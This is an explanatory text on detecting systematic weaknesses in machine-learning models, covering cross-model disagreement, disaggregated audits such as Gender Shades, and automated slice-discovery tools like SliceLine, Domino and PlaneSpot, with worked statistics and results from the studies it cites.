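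### Disagreement as a signal of where to look

A second adviser can be useful even if it shares the first one's blind spot, provided the user checks the cases where they disagree. The two advisers with the same weak slice would disagree on about 875 of 10,000 yes-or-no cases. A user who checked only those cases, about 9% of the total, and always found the right answer would correct 437 of the first adviser's 600 errors. But the user would correct 96% of the errors outside the slice and only 30% of those inside it, so the remaining errors would be even more concentrated in the blind spot.

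*Beyond Leaderboards* (2026), which describes a method for comparing models on a particular application, reports an example from a software-migration task. The developers had accepted a wrong translation that caused no visible failure, and they discovered the error only because a second model, which they were trying out to save money, produced something different. Disagreement doesn't prove that either model is wrong, since a task can have several good solutions, but it is a reason to check.

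The second model does not even have to write its own answer. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, ran the first model's answer through a second model and recorded the probability that the second gave to each token (a word or part of a word). Their score is

exp(−average of log p)

where p is the second model's probability for a token. If an answer has two tokens with probabilities of 50% and 2%, the score is 10. If both have a probability of 50%, it is 2. A high score means that the second model would have been unlikely to write that answer. In one example, a Llama model answered 1942 when asked what year the United States entered the Second World War, and a Qwen model gave that answer a low probability. (The right year is 1941.)

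On a general-knowledge test, this score had an average AUC of 0.73 for distinguishing wrong answers from right ones, compared with 0.59 for the first model's own uncertainty. When one 7-billion-parameter model, Qwen, checked another, OLMo, the AUC was 0.90, while OLMo's own uncertainty was no better than guessing. But on a trivia test, Llama's own uncertainty sometimes worked better than the score. All the models in the study were small by current standards. Having the second model write an answer for comparison was more accurate, but took ten to a hundred times as much computation.

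None of this exposes errors on which both models agree. Gorbett and colleagues found a way to detect some of these without knowing the right answers. They gave models pairs of claims of which exactly one is true, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is greater than 72". If two models both accept both claims, they must share an error. In the paper's example, two models both accept the false claim in 10 of 100 pairs, and in 6 of those 10 they also both accept the true one. Anyone can count those 6 without knowing which claims are true, so the rate of shared errors must be at least 6%. In the other 4, at least one model rejects the true claim, so its answers are consistent but wrong, and the check misses the shared error. Models that rarely contradict themselves can therefore pass this check and still share many errors.

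The researchers also trained a classifier to detect shared errors from the models' internal activity. Its AUC was 0.82 on the kinds of claim it was trained on, but only about 0.65 on new kinds.

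## Testing groups that can be named in advance

Two advisers with the same blind spot will often agree on a wrong answer, but test cases with known answers can expose the blind spot if someone looks at the right group of cases. If a developer can name that group in advance, finding the weakness takes little more than sorting the results. Researchers call this disaggregated evaluation. The developer chooses attributes that might matter, such as a patient's age or the type of scanner, divides the test cases by them, and reports the results for each group. The report should include types of error as well as accuracy, because a system can be 90% accurate in two groups while missing diseases in one and raising false alarms in the other.

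Sorting the cases requires labels for the attributes, which many data sets lack. *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (Yang, Hong and colleagues, 2024) describes SemSlicer, a tool that uses a language model to add them. The user writes a criterion, such as whether the patient mentions a relative's opinion, and the model labels every case by it.

### The facial analysis audit

The best-known disaggregated evaluation, *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), audited commercial systems from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that classify a face as male or female. Most people in existing test sets were lighter-skinned, and only 4.4% of the 500 people in one US government set were darker-skinned women. The researchers therefore collected photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three Nordic countries. A dermatologist rated each person's skin on a six-point scale,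 and the researchers counted the three darkest types as "darker".

| Share of faces misclassified | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 6.3% | 10.0% | 12.1% |
| Lighter-skinned men | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 1.7% | 6.0% | 7.1% |
| Darker-skinned men | 6.0% | 0.7% | 12.0% |
| Darker-skinned women | 20.8% | 34.5% | 34.7% |

Darker-skinned women made up 21% of the faces but between 61% and 72% of each system's errors. Dividing the faces by skin type alone would have hidden much of this. Face++ misclassified 16.5% of darker-skinned people overall, but 0.7% of the men and 34.5% of the women. The overall error rate also depends on the mix of faces. If each group's error rate stayed the same, IBM's overall error would fall from 12% to about 5% on a test with the same mix as the government's set.

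Buolamwini and Gebru checked whether image quality explained the gap, since photographs from the European parliaments tended to be sharper than those from the African ones. They looked at South Africa separately because its photographs were consistent and its parliament had members of every skin type. Microsoft's system misclassified 23.8% of the darker-skinned women there and nobody else. The researchers caution that skin colour may not be the direct cause, as it may be correlated with facial shapes or ways of presenting gender that were rare in the training data.

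All three companies released new versions within seven months. In a follow-up test on the same photographs in August 2018, the gap between the best and worst groups had fallen from 20.8 percentage points to 1.5 for Microsoft, from 33.7 to 3.6 for Face++, and from 34.4 to 16.7 for IBM. Overall accuracy also rose. Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered, misclassified 31.4% and 22.5% of darker-skinned women. Their high error rates suggest that public criticism sped up the improvements at the other three companies, although nobody knows how those two systems performed a year earlier.

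IBM had reported an error rate of 3.5% for darker-skinned women on its own copy of the test, compared with 17% in the follow-up. The company had counted only answers in which its system was more than 99% confident, and leaving out uncertain answers can hide a system's weakness on a particular group.

The weakness remained in some cases. *Does Face Recognition Error Echo Gender Classification Error?* (2021) tested products from Amazon and Microsoft and an open-source classifier on another collection of photographs. All three were least accurate on African-American women.

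### How many cases a slice needs

Buolamwini and Gebru had about 270 photographs of darker-skinned women, but a rare slice usually has far fewer cases. The adviser in the earlier worked example is right in 94% of cases overall and 30% of those in a slice with a 3% share. A random test of 1,000 cases will contain about 30 from that slice. Suppose the adviser gets 9 of them right. A standard way to calculate the range of plausible accuracies is the Wilson interval,

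(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

where p is the measured accuracy, n is the number of cases, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With p = 0.3 and n = 30, it runs from 17% to 48%. That is wide, but even the upper end is far below the adviser's overall accuracy and the person's 85% on the slice, so 30 cases are enough to reveal a weakness this severe.

Thirty cases are too few to detect a milder weakness. If the adviser got 26 of the 30 right, the interval would run from 70% to 95%, and the adviser could be seriously weak on the slice or not weak at all. With 300 cases and a measured accuracy of 30%, the interval narrows to between 25% and 35%. A random test would need 10,000 cases to include 300 from the slice, so it is usually cheaper to deliberately collect extra cases from it. The developer then has to weight each slice by its real share of cases when calculating overall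 accuracy.

A slice that shows no failures in testing may still have a failure rate above zero. If the true failure rate is r, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent cases is (1 − r)ⁿ. This chance drops to 5% when r is about 3/n, so 3/n is the approximate upper limit on r at 95% confidence. Thirty cases without a failure rule out only rates above about 10%, and it takes 300 to rule out rates above about 1%.

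The 3/n limit assumes independent cases. ChatGPT Health recommended the emergency department in all 128 responses about textbook emergencies, but these were variants of only four illnesses. If the 128 responses were independent, the failure rate would be below about 2.3%. With n = 4, 3/n is too rough an approximation, and the exact limit is 53%. The test therefore can't rule out failure on half of all textbook emergencies.

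### False alarms from testing many slices

Testing more slices makes it more likely that one of them will look weak by chance. Suppose a developer has recorded 20 yes-or-no attributes and wants to test every combination of up to three. There are 20 × 2 = 40 slices defined by one attribute, 190 × 4 = 760 defined by two, and 1,140 × 8 = 9,120 defined by three, for a total of 9,920. If the adviser is equally good on all of them and each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the developer should expect about 496 false alarms. Because the slices overlap, the false alarms will tend to cluster, but the expected number stays the same.

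The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. This sets the threshold for each slice at about 0.0005%, which keeps the chance of even one false alarm below 5% but makes the test miss more real weaknesses. For an adviser that is right 94% of the time, five errors in a slice of 30 cases are enough to flag a weakness at the ordinary 5% threshold. With the correction, it takes 11. The corrected test would still flag the adviser with 21 errors in its slice, but it would usually miss one whose true accuracy on a slice was 75%.

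A more lenient approach limits the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false alarms among all alarms. This often suits a search for blind spots, because a developer who investigates 20 flagged slices can tolerate one false alarm.

Confirming weaknesses on fresh data is simpler and more convincing. The developer searches one set of cases, writes down a few candidate slices, and tests only those on cases that were not used in the search. If none of ten candidates is a real weakness, testing each at the 5% level will produce half a false alarm on average. Fresh cases also correct the accuracy measured in the search, which tends to be too low because the search favours slices where the adviser made more errors by chance.

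### Automatic search over combinations

Checking thousands of combinations by hand is impractical, so researchers have written programs to do it. *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation* (Chung, Kraska and colleagues, 2018) describes one called Slice Finder. It takes a model and a table of test cases with their attributes and correct answers. It converts numbers such as ages into ranges, then looks for slices, which are groups of cases that share a few attribute values, such as "Germany and male".

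Slice Finder compares the model's loss on each slice S with its loss on all the other cases, R. A significance test checks whether the difference could be chance. The program also calculates an effect size, which shows whether the difference is large enough to matter:

effect size = √2 × (average loss on S − average loss on R) / √(variance on S + variance on R)

In the worked example, the weak slice has an effect size of about 1.9 when each error counts as a loss of 1 and each right answer as 0. By a common rule of thumb, an effect size above 1.3 is very large.

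The search starts with single attributes and adds conditions step by step. It gives priority to slices with few conditions and does not report a narrower slice if a broader version of it already qualifies. To limit false discoveries, it uses alpha-investing, in which each test uses up part of a fixed allowance for errors and each discovery restores some of it.

Chung and colleagues illustrate the problem using a model that predicts from US census data whether someone earns more than $50,000. Its average loss was 0.35 overall, 0.41 for men and 0.22 for women. Loss rose with education and reached 0.56 for people with doctorates, who made up only about 400 of the 30,000 people.

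Sagadeeva and Boehm (2021), in *SliceLine*, point out that Slice Finder's preference for broad slices can hide the worst ones. Their program instead gives each slice a score and guarantees to find the K highest-scoring slices, where the user chooses K. Let e be the average error on all n cases, and let e_S be the average error on a slice with n_S cases. The score is

α(e_S/e − 1) − (1 − α)(n/n_S − 1)

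The first term raises a slice's score when its error rate is high, and the second lowers the score when the slice is small. The user sets α, which determines how much each term counts. Only slices with a score above zero qualify.

SliceLine can avoid checking most combinations because adding a condition can never increase the number of cases in a slice or its total error. If "over eighty" has too few cases, so does "over eighty and taking blood thinners", and the program can skip every narrower slice. It also calculates the highest score that any narrower version of a slice could reach, and skips those versions if that score is not above zero or is no better than the K-th best so far. The output is a list of slices with their scores, errors and sizes.

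Whether SliceLine finds a rare slice depends heavily on its settings. At α = 0.5, the value in the paper's outline of the algorithm, no slice can score above zero, because it would need to contain more errors than the whole data set. The weak slice in the worked example has almost 12 times the average error rate but only 3% of the cases, so it scores above zero only if α is higher than about 0.75. By default, SliceLine also ignores slices with fewer than 32 cases, so in a test of 1,000 cases it would skip this one, which has 30, whatever the value of α.

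Sagadeeva and Boehm did not formally correct for multiple tests. They argue that false discoveries are unlikely because the slices are usually large and a person inspects a short list. That seems optimistic for slices near the minimum size, since slices with extreme scores due to chance tend to appear at the top of a long ranking. A later program, *AutoSlicer* (2022), combines a minimum size with significance tests. The search itself seems reliable, though, because Kotsampougioukoglou and Tsoumakos repeated the SliceLine experiments and got matching results.

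These programs were designed for tables, but they also work on images that have descriptive labels. *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions* (2025) applies SliceLine to vision models, using attributes such as a person's gender and how much of the person is hidden.

### Predicting the adviser's errors

An auditor can also search for weak groups without listing combinations, by training a second model to predict the first model's errors. This works only if the errors are related to something in the inputs. If the second model succeeds on new cases, those with the highest predicted errors form a weak group.

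Kim, Ghorbani and Zou (2018), in *Multiaccuracy*, developed this into a formal test. Let f(x) be the probability that the adviser gives to "yes" for case x, and let y(x) be 1 if the right answer is yes and 0 if it is no. The adviser is multiaccurate if, for every function c in a chosen collection,

average over all cases of c(x) × (f(x) − y(x)) ≤ ε

where ε is a small tolerance. In the simplest version, c(x) is 1 for members of a group and 0 for everyone else, so the condition limits how much the adviser overestimates the answer in that group. A second function, with −1 in place of 1, limits underestimates. Because the average covers all cases, small groups get less protection. With a tolerance of 0.01, a group with 3% of the cases could have an average bias of 33 percentage points and still pass.

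Opposite errors can also cancel out. If the adviser diagnoses a disease in 20 healthy members of a group and misses it in 20 sick ones, its average bias there may be zero. Kim and colleagues audit cases with a "yes" prediction separately from those with a "no", so that all the errors within each set go in the same direction.

The researchers tested the method on their own gender classifier, using the photographs from *Gender Shades*. The auditor, a simple linear model, received a compressed version of each photograph but no labels for race, skin colour or gender. After each round, the method adjusted the classifier's predictions to reduce the errors the auditor had learned to predict.

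| Share of faces misclassified | Before | After five rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 9.9% | 3.9% |
| Darker-skinned women | 39.8% | 12.5% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 5.2% | 1.0% |
| Darker-skinned men | 1.0% | 2.9% |
| Lighter-skinned men | 0.0% | 0.8% |

The audit needed only 855 photographs. Kim and colleagues prove a "do no harm" guarantee that limits how much the error rate can rise for any group the auditor can identify, but the limit still allows that rate to more than triple. Men's errors increased in this test, though from a very low level.

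The auditor's predictions also helped people describe the weakness. In the first round, the photographs with the largest predicted errors showed women, and those with the smallest showed men in suits. In the second round, after the first correction, the photographs with the largest predicted errors all showed dark-skinned women.

Multicalibration is stricter because it requires predictions to match actual rates at each level of confidence within each group. When the adviser predicts an 80% chance of disease for members of a group, about 80% of them should have it. Suppose the adviser predicts 20% for half of a group and 80% for the other half, but the true rates are 40% and 60%. The average prediction of 50% is right, so the adviser can pass a test of average bias for that group. But it is overconfident in both directions and fails multicalibration.

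An audit of either kind that finds nothing is weaker evidence than one that finds something. The auditor may have too few cases or too simple a model, or the inputs may lack the feature that distinguishes the weak group.

### When a difference between groups misleads

Even a well-measured difference in performance between groups does not prove that an adviser treats one of them badly. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Harris and colleagues, 2025) shows that the best possible predictor will usually perform unequally if the groups really differ, for instance because one has been more exposed to causes of disease.

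In an invented example, the best possible adviser correctly diagnoses a disease in 95% of patients with clear symptoms and 70% of patients with unclear ones. Symptoms are clear in 80% of patients in group A but only 40% in group B. The adviser is therefore right for 90% of group A and 80% of group B, even though it is equally accurate for patients with the same symptoms in either group. Lowering its accuracy for group A to 80% would close the gap without helping anyone.

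Pfohl and colleagues recommend adding a controlled comparison to the usual one. The evaluator reweights all the test cases so that some characteristic, here the symptoms, is as common as it is in group B, then compares the reweighted accuracy with group B's actual accuracy. In the example, both are 80%, so symptoms explain the whole gap. If the adviser did worse for group B even on cases with the same symptoms, the two accuracies would differ.

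The evaluator should choose what to control for based on how the groups differ. Controlling for the inputs works if the same inputs imply the same risk in every group. If the groups differ only in how common the disease is, and the adviser doesn't know which group a patient belongs to, the evaluator should control for the diagnosis instead. If the data leave out part of the population, as the bank's records do by covering only approved loans, neither comparison is reliable unless the evaluator knows or assumes how the selection happened.

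The controlled comparison can also hide an adviser's weakness, as Pfohl and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose an adviser has seen few unclear cases in training and gets only 55% of them right in both groups. Overall, it is right for 87% of group A and 71% of group B. Reweighting by symptoms removes this gap, although a better adviser would be right for 80% of group B. With the ordinary comparison, someone would at least have asked why the adviser does worse for group B.

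One way to tell whether a group's cases are inherently hard is to see whether anyone can do better on them. Microsoft cut its error rate for darker-skinned women in the *Gender Shades* photographs from 20.8% to about 1.5%, so those faces were not inherently hard to classify.

### Auditing the data before training

A developer can look for likely weaknesses before there is an adviser to test. Researchers at Johns Hopkins University and the US Food and Drug Administration have built a tool for this, called G-AUDIT. *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues, 2025) describes the tool, which works on images, text and tables. Its forerunner, *Data AUDIT* (2023), covered only images. ICT&Health's *New tool detects hidden bias in medical AI* (2026) reported the publication of the researchers' study in July.

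G-AUDIT looks for possible shortcuts by measuring two properties of every recorded attribute. Utility is how much knowing the attribute reduces uncertainty about the right answer. Detectability is how well a model can infer the attribute from the data the adviser will receive. A shortcut needs both. For example, the year a photograph was taken may predict the diagnosis, but a model can exploit this only if the photograph contains some trace of the year.

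To measure detectability, G-AUDIT trains a model on part of the data to predict the attribute and tests it on the rest, rotating the parts until it has a prediction for every case. When the disease affects the image, the model might predict the attribute just by recognising the disease. G-AUDIT avoids this by training separate models for cases with and without the disease.

The researchers applied it to 25,331 photographs of skin lesions labeled as malignant or benign. Both measures have a minimum of 0, and higher values mean a stronger link.

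| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year of the photograph | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Original image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Original image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Patient's age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Patient's sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

The year and the image dimensions probably stand in for the camera or the clinic. Both remained detectable even after the researchers resized all the images to one format, which supports the earlier suspicion about the retina photographs, where image width revealed the diagnosis.

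Drenkow and colleagues estimated how much damage a utility as low as 0.05 could do. They added an artificial mark to the images, chose how strongly it was linked to the diagnosis, and trained models on the result. They then reversed the link in the test images. When the mark's utility matched that of the real attributes, the models' AUC fell by about 0.2. This is a worst case, because the mark was perfectly detectable and a complete reversal is unlikely in practice.

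In intensive care records, the tool flagged missing measurements, such as an absent temperature reading, as highly detectable. Deciding whether such an attribute is a shortcut or a legitimate clue requires medical judgement. Age, for example, may legitimately help predict cancer.

Drenkow and colleagues write that their procedure would have found the chest-drain shortcut automatically, but it could have done so only if the data recorded which patients had a drain. The collection of chest X-rays did not include that information.

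## Grouping errors when no labels name the groups

A radiologist discovered the chest-drain weakness by reading through a model's errors and noticing what many of them had in common. Slice discovery tries to automate that step. A program searches for groups of cases that resemble each other and that the adviser often gets wrong, without any labels that name the groups. Most methods follow the same outline:

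1. Turn each test case into an embedding, a list of numbers by which a model represents the case, so that similar cases lie close together.
2. Add information about how the adviser did on the case, such as its prediction, its confidence or its loss.
3. Cluster the cases, which means sorting them into groups with similar numbers.
4. Rank the groups by how badly the adviser does on them.
5. Have a person or a language model look at the top groups and describe what their members have in common.

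The second step is difficult because an embedding may contain hundreds of numbers. If a program just adds the loss as one more, the others will probably outweigh it, as *Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) found. The program then groups cases by what they look like, regardless of whether the adviser gets them wrong.

### Domino

Domino takes its embeddings from a model trained on both images and text. For everyday photographs it uses CLIP, a network trained on 400 million captioned images to give a picture and text that describes it similar embeddings. Eyuboglu and colleagues expected CLIP to represent X-rays poorly, so they trained similar networks on X-rays and radiologists' reports.

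Domino then fits a mixture model, which treats the cases as coming from a fixed number of hidden groups (25 in the researchers' experiments). Each group has a typical embedding with some spread around it, a typical mix of right answers and a typical mix of predictions. The program looks for the groups that make the actual data most probable. It does this by maximising

Σᵢ log Σⱼ P(j) · P(zᵢ | j) · P(yᵢ | j)^γ · P(ŷᵢ | j)^γ

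Here i runs over the cases and j over the groups. P(j) is group j's share of the cases, zᵢ is the embedding of case i, yᵢ is the right answer and ŷᵢ is the adviser's prediction. The exponent γ sets how much the answers and predictions count compared with the embedding. At γ = 0, the program ignores errors.

Eyuboglu and colleagues set γ to 10. Suppose the adviser predicts "healthy" for 90% of the cases in one group and 60% of those in another. At γ = 1, a "healthy" prediction favours the first group by a factor of 1.5. At γ = 10, the factor is 1.5¹⁰, or about 58. A high γ therefore produces groups that contain mostly one kind of error, such as sick patients the adviser called healthy, but the cases in each group may look less alike. The researchers recommend lowering γ when the groups make no sense, and raising it when the adviser does no worse on them than elsewhere.

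To fit the model, the program starts with groups in which almost all cases share the same correct answer and the same prediction. It then estimates how likely each case is to belong to each group, uses those estimates to recalculate the groups' typical values, and repeats these two steps.

Many of the 25 groups consist of cases that the adviser gets right, so Domino reports only those in which the mix of predictions differs most from the mix of right answers. But a group with 50 missed diseases and 50 false alarms has as many positive predictions as positive cases, so it scores zero on this measure even though its error rate is 100%. Domino's ranking therefore works only if each group contains mainly one kind of error.

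Because CLIP represents text and images in the same way, Domino can also suggest a description of each group. It averages the embeddings in the group, subtracts the average for the group's most common class, and picks from thousands of candidate phrases the one that best matches what is left. Without the subtraction, the best description of a group of bird photographs might just be "bird".

Eyuboglu and colleagues tested Domino on 1,235 combinations of model and data in which they had planted weak slices by making a subclass rare, giving some of its examples wrong labels, or linking an irrelevant feature to the answer. Domino found 36% of the planted slices, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. For photographs, its first choice of description was the slice's name or a synonym in 35% to 41% of cases, depending on the type of weakness.

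When the weakness came from a shortcut, photographs were handled better by a much simpler method that only grouped cases by correct answer and prediction. If a model relies on chest drains to detect collapsed lungs, most of the cases it misses have no drain, so a list of its misses already comes close to the slice of collapsed lungs without drains.

### PlaneSpot and other methods

*Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models* (Plumb, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) introduced PlaneSpot, which uses the adviser's own internal representation instead of CLIP's. It compresses the numbers from the layer just before the adviser's output to two per case, using scvis, a program originally for identifying cell types. Each case becomes a point in a square with sides of length 1.

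PlaneSpot works on one class at a time, so low confidence in that class usually means an error. It multiplies the adviser's confidence by a weight w and adds the result to the map as a third coordinate. The researchers chose w = 0.025, so the difference between no confidence and complete confidence counts as much as 2.5% of the map's width. In 20 trial models, PlaneSpot found 57% of the known blind spots when w was zero, 95% at 0.025 and 87% at 0.1.

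The program then fits a mixture model to the three coordinates, using a standard criterion to choose the number of groups, and ranks the groups by

error rate × number of errors

In the earlier worked example, the weak slice would score 0.70 × 210 = 147, while all the other cases would score 0.04 × 390 ≈ 16. A group of five cases that were all wrong would score 5. The ranking therefore favours groups that are both weak and large.

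Other methods change one or more of these steps. *The Spotlight* (d'Eon, d'Eon and colleagues, 2021) describes Spotlight, a method that searches the embedding space for a single region with a high average loss and a minimum size, instead of dividing up all the cases. It then discounts the cases it has found and searches again. One such region showed that a model trained on English text consistently classified Spanish product reviews as negative.

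*No Subclass Left Behind* (Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues, 2020) introduces GEORGE, a method that clusters the examples within each labelled class and then retrains the model to do better on the cluster where it performs worst. This raised accuracy on the worst subclass by up to 22 percentage points.

*Error Discovery By Clustering Influence Embeddings* (Wang, Adebayo and colleagues, 2023) groups test cases by which training examples most affected the model's loss on them, so that the errors in a group should have the same cause. One group contained 139 news articles about companies such as Google and Intel. The model's answer matched the label on only 3% of them, mostly because it answered "business" when the label was "science/technology". Wang and colleagues suspect that the labels were wrong, so even a clear pattern of errors may come from bad labels rather than a weakness in the model.

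### Testing the methods on planted blind spots

Nobody has a complete list of a real model's blind spots. If a method returns a group that fits none of the available labels, the group may be a false alarm or a weakness nobody knew about. A test on real data can show whether a method finds the known weaknesses, but not how many others it misses.

Plumb and colleagues avoided this problem with SpotCheck, which generates simple images of squares, rectangles, circles and text. They train a model to detect whether an image contains a square. They choose one or more combinations of features, such as a striped blue square and orange text on a speckled background, and mislabel every training image with one of those combinations, so the model learns to get such images wrong. Because the researchers control every feature, they can check that the model has no other blind spots.

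A group belongs to a blind spot if at least 80% of the group's images come from that blind spot. A method has found a blind spot if the groups belonging to it together contain at least 80% of the blind spot's images. The discovery rate is the share of blind spots found, and the false discovery rate is the share of returned groups that belong to no blind spot. The researchers tested PlaneSpot, Spotlight, Domino and Barlow, which is based on decision trees, on 100 models with one to three blind spots each.

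They also planted blind spots such as "zebras" and "elephants with people" in models trained on real photographs, and lowered both 80% thresholds to 50%. The results in the last column come from the 65 models that had learned the intended blind spots.

| Method | Discovery rate, synthetic images | False discovery rate, synthetic images | Discovery rate, real photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| PlaneSpot | 88% | 2% | 48% |
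| Spotlight | 79% | 9% | 14% |
| Domino | 64% | 7% | 38% |
| Barlow | 43% | 3% | 9% |

Wang and colleagues report that their method had a discovery rate of 91% and a false discovery rate of 15% on their own version of SpotCheck. All these false discovery rates may be too low, because the calculation leaves out models on which a method found nothing. The researchers could not calculate a false discovery rate for the real photographs, because the models might have had other weaknesses.

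All four methods found a smaller share of the blind spots when a model had several, and their false discovery rates rose. Tests with only one planted weakness per model, like the one for Domino, are therefore likely to be too optimistic. Much of the problem was that the methods merged separate blind spots into one group. When PlaneSpot missed a blind spot, an average of 57% of its images were in merged groups. The researchers looked at the maps for the ten models where this happened most, and in eight they could easily see the blind spots as separate areas, so the clustering step had merged blind spots that the embedding had kept apart.

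The planted blind spots may differ from natural ones, which seldom arise because every training label for a group of images is wrong. Plumb and colleagues also tried leaving the chosen images out of the training data, but none of 50 models then developed the intended weaknesses. They could also tune each method on models whose blind spots they knew, which a developer with a real adviser can't do. The choice of settings matters a great deal, since Domino's discovery rate on the 20 trial models ranged from 48% to 72% depending on γ.

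### What people make of the groups

Automatic descriptions of the groups can be poor, as attempts to describe OODSelect's subsets showed, so most methods rely on a person to look at the group. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) tested whether the conclusions people draw this way are correct.

The researchers recruited 15 computer science students who knew some machine learning, and trained a model to recognise objects in everyday photographs. Domino and PlaneSpot each produced 20 groups, four for each of five objects: aeroplanes, trains, giraffes, skis and broccoli. The researchers made another 20 from random errors. Three participants looked at each group. Each saw up to 20 photographs, with a red border around each error, and wrote one description of where the model did badly. This gave 180 descriptions, or hypotheses, 120 of them about the 40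 groups from Domino and PlaneSpot.

To check a hypothesis, the researchers searched for photographs that might fit it, confirmed the matches by eye, and measured the model's accuracy on up to 40 of them. They counted the hypothesis as correct if that accuracy was more than 20 percentage points below the model's accuracy on a sample of typical photographs of the same object. They found enough matching photographs to test 136 of the 180 hypotheses. Participants' hypotheses were correct 73% of the time with Domino, 49% with PlaneSpot and 35% with random errors.

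The shares depended heavily on how the researchers did the check. In one alternative, they compared the model's accuracy on the photographs the search found with its accuracy on all photographs of the object. In another, they also changed the search to favour photographs that fitted the description better than they fitted the object's name alone. The changed search found more matches, but they tended to be harder photographs.

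| Method of checking | Domino | PlaneSpot | Random errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison with typical photographs | 73% | 49% | 35% |
| Comparison with all photographs | 53% | 41% | 20% |
| Comparison with all photographs, different search | 89% | 67% | 48% |

The order stayed the same, but only Domino was significantly better than random errors. The evidence for that difference is weaker than the test result implies, because the analysis treated the hypotheses as independent when up to three of them concerned the same group. Domino also ranked above PlaneSpot, the reverse of the SpotCheck results, so a method that is good at finding planted blind spots may not be as good at helping people understand natural ones.

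In their instructions to participants, Johnson and colleagues use tennis rackets to explain what a real weakness is. A model recognises the racket in 86.6% of photographs with people but only 41.2% of those without. These figures measure the model's performance on each kind of photograph, whereas a slice discovery program returns a small group of photographs that it selected partly because the model got them wrong.

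Suppose a test contains 200 photographs of rackets on clay courts, and the model gets 180 of them right. If a program puts the 20 errors in one group, that group will contain only misclassified photographs of clay courts. Someone who saw only this group would conclude that the model can't recognise rackets on clay, although it gets 90% of them right. Plumb and colleagues make the same point with photographs of zebras.

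A group can therefore look coherent without being a real weakness. In the study, the number of photographs that fitted a participant's description had a correlation of only 0.06 with whether the hypothesis was correct. When at least 15 of the 20 photographs fitted, 60% of the hypotheses were correct, compared with 61% of all hypotheses based on Domino and PlaneSpot.

People also describe the same group differently. All three participants gave equivalent descriptions for only 25% of the 40 groups, and for 30% they gave three different ones. Photographs usually have several things in common. A racket lying on a bed fits "without people", "without a tennis ball" and "inside of a residence", all of which the instructions list as good descriptions. The model may have trouble with only one of these, and a developer who picks the wrong one will collect the wrong photographs to fix the model.

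Merged groups probably add to the disagreement. In a pilot study where participants could write freely, many described a group as two different things joined by "or". Participants in the main study could give only one description, so anyone looking at a merged group had to choose which part to describe.

The remedy is to test the description on fresh cases, as with slices found by searching thousands of combinations. Johnson and colleagues suggest building tools that let people do this immediately and that deliberately show them cases that contradict their description. They expect this would counter confirmation bias.

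### Monitoring medical models

Slice discovery might also help hospitals monitor models already in use. *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications* (Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) adapts Domino for this purpose by leaving the right answers out of its formula. This version groups images by appearance and by the model's predictions, so it can assign a new patient to a group before anyone knows the diagnosis. Measuring accuracy in each group still requires diagnoses.

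They applied it to a model that detects enlarged hearts on chest X-rays and another that tells malignant skin lesions from benign ones. For each model, the program sorted one set of images into 15 groups, then assigned separate test images to those groups, using 22,281 X-rays for the first model and 68,496 skin images for the second.

In an artificial trial, the researchers added two marks to the X-rays, a hospital tag and bright vertical lines. At the strongest setting, each mark appeared on 80% of the training images with an enlarged heart and 20% of those without. An evaluator who knew only about the lines would have missed the much larger difference in accuracy caused by the tag. The program had no labels for either mark, but the groups it produced showed that difference.

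On the unaltered X-rays, it repeatedly found groups on which the model's accuracy was below 60%, while accuracy on most groups was around 90%. Sorting patients by recorded information such as age and sex revealed no such weak groups. Among the skin images, it found a group of 721 benign and 17 malignant lesions on which the model was right only 5% of the time.

That last result is less alarming than it sounds. The group had only 17 malignant lesions, so at least 680 of the errors were benign lesions that the model called malignant. The program uses predictions to form its groups, and for skin it gave them a high weight (γ = 50), so it could easily have put many of the lesions that the model called malignant in one group. Malignant lesions are rare in this collection, so most of the model's positive predictions may be wrong whatever the lesions look like. Sorting patients by age or sex can't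 select errors in this way, so the comparison favours slice discovery.

The groups may still have a visual pattern, because the groups of skin lesions tended to share a colour and size. The X-ray groups did not match patients' age, sex or ethnicity, and a doctor could not recognise a weak group without a description. A program could still warn the doctor when a new X-ray falls into a weak group, if accuracy in that group stayed low for later patients. Eyuboglu and colleagues had trained their own model, but a hospital might not need to, because general-purpose CLIP worked about as well on the X-rays as a version trained on biomedical images.

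### Asking people for a few labels

These methods involve people only at the end, whereas *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wald and colleagues, 2025) involves them earlier. In the paper's example, someone notices that GPT-5 wrongly answers "Montreal" when asked whether London or Montreal is further north, perhaps because it associates cold places with the north. A program then looks for other errors that might follow the same pattern, such as advice to go south from Ulaanbaatar to Paris, and asks a person whether they belong with the first. A classifier learns from each reply and helps choose the next case to ask about.

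The researchers tested this on a collection of online comments, using the internal representations of the language model Llama 3.1 8B. People had already labelled the slices, which included comments about women or Christians and comments that drew reactions such as "disagree" or "sad". A classifier predicted whether each comment belonged to a slice. For "disagree", the best classifier was right 85.8% of the time with 250 of the 12,504 available labels. Requesting labels for the comments whose classification was least certain worked better than requesting them for random comments.

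A simpler classifier learned to recognise comments about women or Christians from a few hundred labels, but hardly improved at recognising "disagree" or "sad" with fewer than 1,000. Comments about a group of people tend to share words, while people can disagree with almost anything. The classifier did somewhat better on "disagree" when it used features from a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a model's internal activity into many separate features. With them, it reached 83.0% from 1,000 labels, compared with 81.0% from 3,500 labels without them.

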